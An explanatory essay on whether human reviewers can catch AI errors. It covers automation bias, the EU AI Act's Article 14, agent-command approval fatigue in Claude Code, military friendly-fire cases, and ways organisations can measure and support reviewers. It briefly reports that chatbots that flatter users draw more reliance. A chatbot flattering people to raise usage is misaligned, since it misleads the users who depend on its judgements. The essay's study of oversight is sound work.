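People often prefer the designs that help them least. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex, and those who trusted and liked their version more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Bo and colleagues' participants rated the advice less helpful under all three modified designs, including the one that only added a reminder. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found "what if" questions more helpful than questions about assumptions, although those who got the "what if" questions accepted more flawed drafts.

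This is unsurprising, since users notice the extra effort but mostly don't see the errors it helps them avoid. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that an analysis of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A company that chooses between designs by asking users which they like will tend to remove the steps that make them think. If it keeps those steps, some users will switch to a competitor whose assistant answers immediately.

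Users may not notice what they lose by switching. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that people underestimate how often they ask chatbots to make personal decisions or moral judgements for them. They asked more often when the chatbot was flattering or biased, so a company that measures success by chatbot use could be rewarded for flattery.

Xu and colleagues blame a commercial belief that the best product has the least friction. Their main evidence is a computer classification of 1,223 research papers, 67% of which favoured making AI easier to use in 2026. Because the classification covers what researchers study, it is only indirect evidence of what companies sell.

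Competition should be less of a threat to designs that make checking faster. A link that opens at the right sentence, or a drawn path that visibly crosses a wall, saves work for anyone who intended to check, so companies can advertise such features as conveniences. Steps that only slow people down are more likely to survive where the buyer also pays for the mistakes. A hospital that is liable for triage errors may accept software that takes 20 seconds longer per patient, but someone using a free chatbot can switch to another.

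## Whether human oversight can catch AI errors

Many laws and workplaces require a person to check an AI's proposals for errors before they take effect. For example, a caseworker signs off a benefit decision, or a programmer approves an AI agent's commands before they run. The reviewer may see hundreds of proposals a day, nearly all of them right, and people are bad at spotting rare errors. Even a reviewer who misses many errors adds protection if they fix more than they introduce, provided the organisation doesn't accept a worse AI because somebody is checking it.

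### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known rule of this sort. It applies to "high-risk" AI, a category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage but not most everyday use of chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply such a system must build it so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate:

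- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

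According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many cases one person may review in a day or specifies how long a review should take, so it is unclear whether giving a reviewer 20 seconds per case would be enough.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The start date is now 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use before those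 dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation softened a separate duty on staff training, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a problem in making the supplier responsible for people's awareness of automation bias, because the bias also depends on the conditions in which they use the system. For example, a company that sells triage software can warn about over-reliance, but it can't decide how many nurses are on shift. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since a regulator would have to establish whether a reviewer was "aware".

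### The case for a reviewer and Green's objection

The first argument for rules requiring human oversight is that a person on the spot may know something the software doesn't. A caseworker can call an applicant whose declared income doesn't match the records, and may learn of a hardship that the forms don't cover. People sometimes overrule software successfully. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists called back fewer than half of the women whom the AI had placed in its highest-risk group. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Requiring oversight by law also stops companies from selling systems that nobody can override or switch off.

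Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022). Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that training helps only to a limited extent. Green also argues that requiring oversight can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who will check the results. If the official catches very few errors, the algorithm is still used and the public has a false sense of security.

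Some of the best evidence for the first objection comes from the European Commission's own researchers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

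In one study, professionals were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as a fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Human reviewers can therefore introduce discrimination as well as miss it in an AI's recommendations.

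These professionals could reject any recommendation and see how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic, but they had no reason to act on that information. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory AI was more accurate than the other one in the researchers' checks (about 91% against 85%). In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. Making people more aware of automation bias would probably do little about this, because the problem was not a failure to notice mistakes.

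### What reviewers need

Defenders of human oversight can argue that it fails mostly where organisations set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change what happens, have access to the relevant information, have self-control (which a person who is exhausted or having a seizure may lack) and want to do the job properly.

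Several well-known failures fit this account. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collects examples. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help each would get. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money from 2016 to 2019. Staff were supposed to validate each debt, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

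Neither case shows what the same staff would have caught with enough time and their managers' backing. The four conditions (enough power, information, self-control and motivation) come close to defining effective oversight, so they leave open how often a real office can meet them all. The Pakistani doctors had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but planted errors still misled many of them.

Green and the defenders would both reject a token reviewer. They differ more on who should prove what. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public then has a say before the agency can adopt the algorithm. The Parliament Magazine article similarly argues for testing oversight case by case. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively,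 but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

### What a day of reviewing achieves

Suppose an AI produces 200 outputs a day and 4 are wrong. The catch rates below are assumptions chosen to show how time and attention trade off. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each output catches half the errors, and one who spends 20 seconds catches a tenth. In the last row, someone sorts the outputs by risk, and the riskier half contains 3 of the 4 errors.

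| Way of reviewing | Minutes a day | Errors found | Errors that get through | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on all 200 | 400 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 20 seconds on all 200 | 67 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 167 |
| Two minutes on the riskier 100 | 200 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 133 |

Carefully reviewing everything takes one person almost a full working day and still misses half of the errors. A quick review misses nearly all of them, but it looks slightly more efficient per error found, which may be why managers find it tempting.

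The table doesn't count correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. If a careful reviewer introduces errors into just 1% of them, reviewing all 200 outputs creates about two errors and fixes two, so the total stays about the same after a full day's work. Reviewing only the riskier half creates about one error and fixes 1.5, a small net gain. A hurried reviewer with the same 1% rate would clearly create more errors than they fixed, although someone who approves almost everything probably introduces fewer.

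Concentrating on risky cases works only if the sorting identifies them accurately. If the riskier half held just 2 of the 4 errors, as a random half would on average, the reviewer would find one. Errors that the AI makes with great confidence could easily end up in the unread half. The Swedish screening programme had a better basis for its sorting than most organisations would, because the researchers could compare the AI's risk scores with the cancers that doctors later found.

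The same figures show how Green's second objection could apply in practice. Say the office's staff, working without AI, get 3 of every 200 decisions wrong. The AI gets 4 wrong, but managers expect a reviewer to catch half of those, leaving 2, which is fewer than the staff make. If the reviewer has 20 seconds per case and catches only a tenth of the errors, 3.6 remain, and the office has adopted a less accurate system because it overestimated the reviewer. Large savings in money or time might still justify using the AI, but that isn't the reason the office gave the public.

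### Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents do this kind of reviewing all day. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests before Anthropic made an automated check the default for most plans in August 2026.

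A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if only one command in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Finding out whether reviewers are paying attention requires checking what they do with commands known to be dangerous.

In an Anthropic test described on the developer website Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The automated check worked equally well early and late in a session. The decline among people fits approval fatigue, although those who work through long sessions may also differ from those who don't.

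The assumption that hurried reviewers catch a tenth of errors was therefore not especially pessimistic, at least for this task. These reviewers had the authority to intervene, since a programmer can refuse a command with one click and usually has no manager telling them not to. But they seem not to have been paying enough attention, or perhaps didn't know enough to see why a command was dangerous.

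Keeping the person as well as the automated check would add little. The check missed 116 commands. If people caught these at the same rate as the others, they would stop about 16 more, raising the total from 89% to roughly 90.5%, but they would still have to answer every request. People might catch more if the commands the check missed were obvious to a human, or fewer if the same well-disguised commands fooled both.

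Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because users who are interrupted less get more done with its product. In its post, Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Comparing catch rates also leaves out how often each method blocks something harmless.

Human review may be more useful for an AI's plans than for its individual commands. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. Some of those rejections must come from programmers who just prefer to do the job another way. Still, reviewing a plan takes one decision about something the programmer cares about, and it comes before the 50 small ones.

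### Military decisions

Soldiers may have to judge an AI's output within seconds, and accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one can kill people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI.

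People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how much people knew. Still, a one-hour course taken to meet a training requirement might move people from wariness to misplaced confidence.

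The participants were members of the public answering a survey. A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared the public with people at the US Military Academy and found that the military group had a more realistic view of AI and was less prone to automation bias. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. The result is encouraging about training, but people who choose a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, and they were not tested in combat. The paper also notes that a flawed system can cause harm because senior officers decided to deploy it, even if no individual operator is biased.

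Two real cases turned out much worse. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, which Horowitz and Kahn cite, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

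The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that Iraq made only nine missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a tiny misclassification rate was likely to produce a few false alarms. Largely automatic operation would have suited a mass missile attack, when crews have no time to question each target, but it gave them little chance to catch the false alarms.

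The people who fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but not the time or information to know that they should. If the software had been right, waiting could have killed them. Their training had also prepared them for the opposite mistake, failing to fire at a real threat. The cases support both the defenders' claim that conditions matter and Green's claim that putting a human in charge of the final step can provide very little protection.

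### What organisations can do

Interface designers cannot control much of what reviewers need. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends many measures to EU institutions, but it is a self-assessment tool and reports no tests of them. The table lists the main options and what researchers know about each.

| Measure | What it is for | Evidence |
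|---|---|---|
| Limits on workload | Giving each review enough time | Indirect and mixed: hurried people are less accurate, but don't reliably follow more wrong advice |
| Planted test errors | Measuring how much reviewers catch, and keeping them alert | Works for measuring; laboratory studies suggest it could help alertness |
| Practice without AI | Keeping the skills needed to judge its output | Plausible, but no direct test of whether it improves oversight |
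| Drills for sudden failure | Making the right response automatic | Paramedics kept rehearsed steps under stress, in a simulation without AI |
| Records of overrides | Finding where the system or its reviewers go wrong | No test of whether keeping them reduces errors |
| Protection for staff who disagree | Removing the fear of overriding | Case histories such as the Polish job centres, but no trial |

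Planting errors is the strongest option, mainly because it lets an organisation measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. It doesn't take many. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches half will almost always find six or more, and one who catches a tenth will almost always find five or fewer. The organisation has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before they affect someone. The planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot only the planted ones.

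Adding test errors may also improve reviewers' attention by making errors less rare. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target object. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. But nobody in that study was reviewing an AI, and going from 4 errors in 200 to 8 in 200 might not be enough to matter.

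A low override rate could mean excellent software or an inattentive reviewer, since even a perfect reviewer would override only 2% of the 200 daily outputs in the example. The EDPS suggests tracking both how often people override the system and how many errors they detect. Making the override rate a target would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by changing outputs at random. Having someone else thoroughly re-examine a sample would be more useful. At 10%, a rate the EDPS gives as an example, the sample would be 20 outputs a day and would include about 8 of the AI's errors over 20 working days. The organisation could then see how many of those errors its reviewers had caught.

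A limit on workload requires managers to calculate how much each reviewer can check. If a reviewer needs at least two minutes per output, one person can't review much more than 200 a day. If the AI's output then doubles, managers must hire another reviewer or have only half of it read. The EDPS also recommends breaks after difficult decisions and rotating people between tasks. Claude Code testers caught much less after 50 requests, which suggests limiting how many decisions reviewers make in a row as well as the hours they work.

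Another common measure is having two people check important decisions, as Article 14 requires for remote biometric identification. If a second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one missed, the pair would find three of the four, and the second check would take another 400 minutes a day. But in simulated flying tasks published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were no better at avoiding automation bias than people working alone. Those crews worked together, whereas the EDPS wants the two people to decide independently. That should help, although both may still see the same persuasive AI output.

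Drills need to cover plausible wrong answers from the AI as well as outages. Rehearsing a wrong answer would be more useful, because an outage is obvious, while staff have to notice a wrong answer before they can respond to it. The EDPS recommends training with known failures of the system for this reason, and repeating the training when an update changes how the system behaves.

Staff need protection because overriding the software is riskier for them personally than following it. A caseworker who makes a mistake by following the software can say that they followed it, but one who makes a mistake by overriding it takes the blame alone. Even someone who thinks the software is probably wrong may decide that correcting it isn't worth the risk. The EDPS recommends that operators have the authority to halt a whole system they suspect is going wrong, without fear of reprisal. A written policy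 won't achieve much if operators have to explain every halt to a manager who is counting completed cases.

### Who is to blame for a missed error

A reviewer who misses an error is usually the last person named on the file, so the blame can fall on them. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed poor detective work. Green uses the arrest to show how requiring human oversight can shift blame from the agency and the software's vendor to front-line staff. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

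According to *Don't blame me* (2026), philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood the situation well enough. In the paper's experiment, people who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with its crash than people who had a choice. These feelings match the two conditions fairly well, though they don't settle who was responsible. An organisation that gives someone a button but no time to think weakens both their causal role and their understanding of the situation.

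In the example of 200 outputs, even a conscientious reviewer with 20 seconds for each will miss 3 or 4 errors on an average day. Whoever set that pace has in effect accepted those errors. Disciplining the reviewer who happened to be on shift when one of them hurt somebody won't reduce the number missed in future, and it may teach other reviewers to hide their mistakes.

Holding reviewers accountable can still help. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But pressure can also backfire, as it may have for the managers who reported relying on AI less appropriately when they felt responsible. A sensible compromise is to hold reviewers responsible for what they control, such as whether they opened the file, and managers responsible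 for the conditions reviewers work in.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that both the human overseer and the company can be at fault. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her, and the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, had been watching a television show on a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company.

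A caseworker who approves a wrong decision at four in the afternoon, after 180 others, is plainly different from a driver who was watching television. The EDPS recommends that organisations respond to failures by looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. After the caseworker's error, that means examining the log of the whole day, including how long they had for each decision and what happened the last time they overrode the system.
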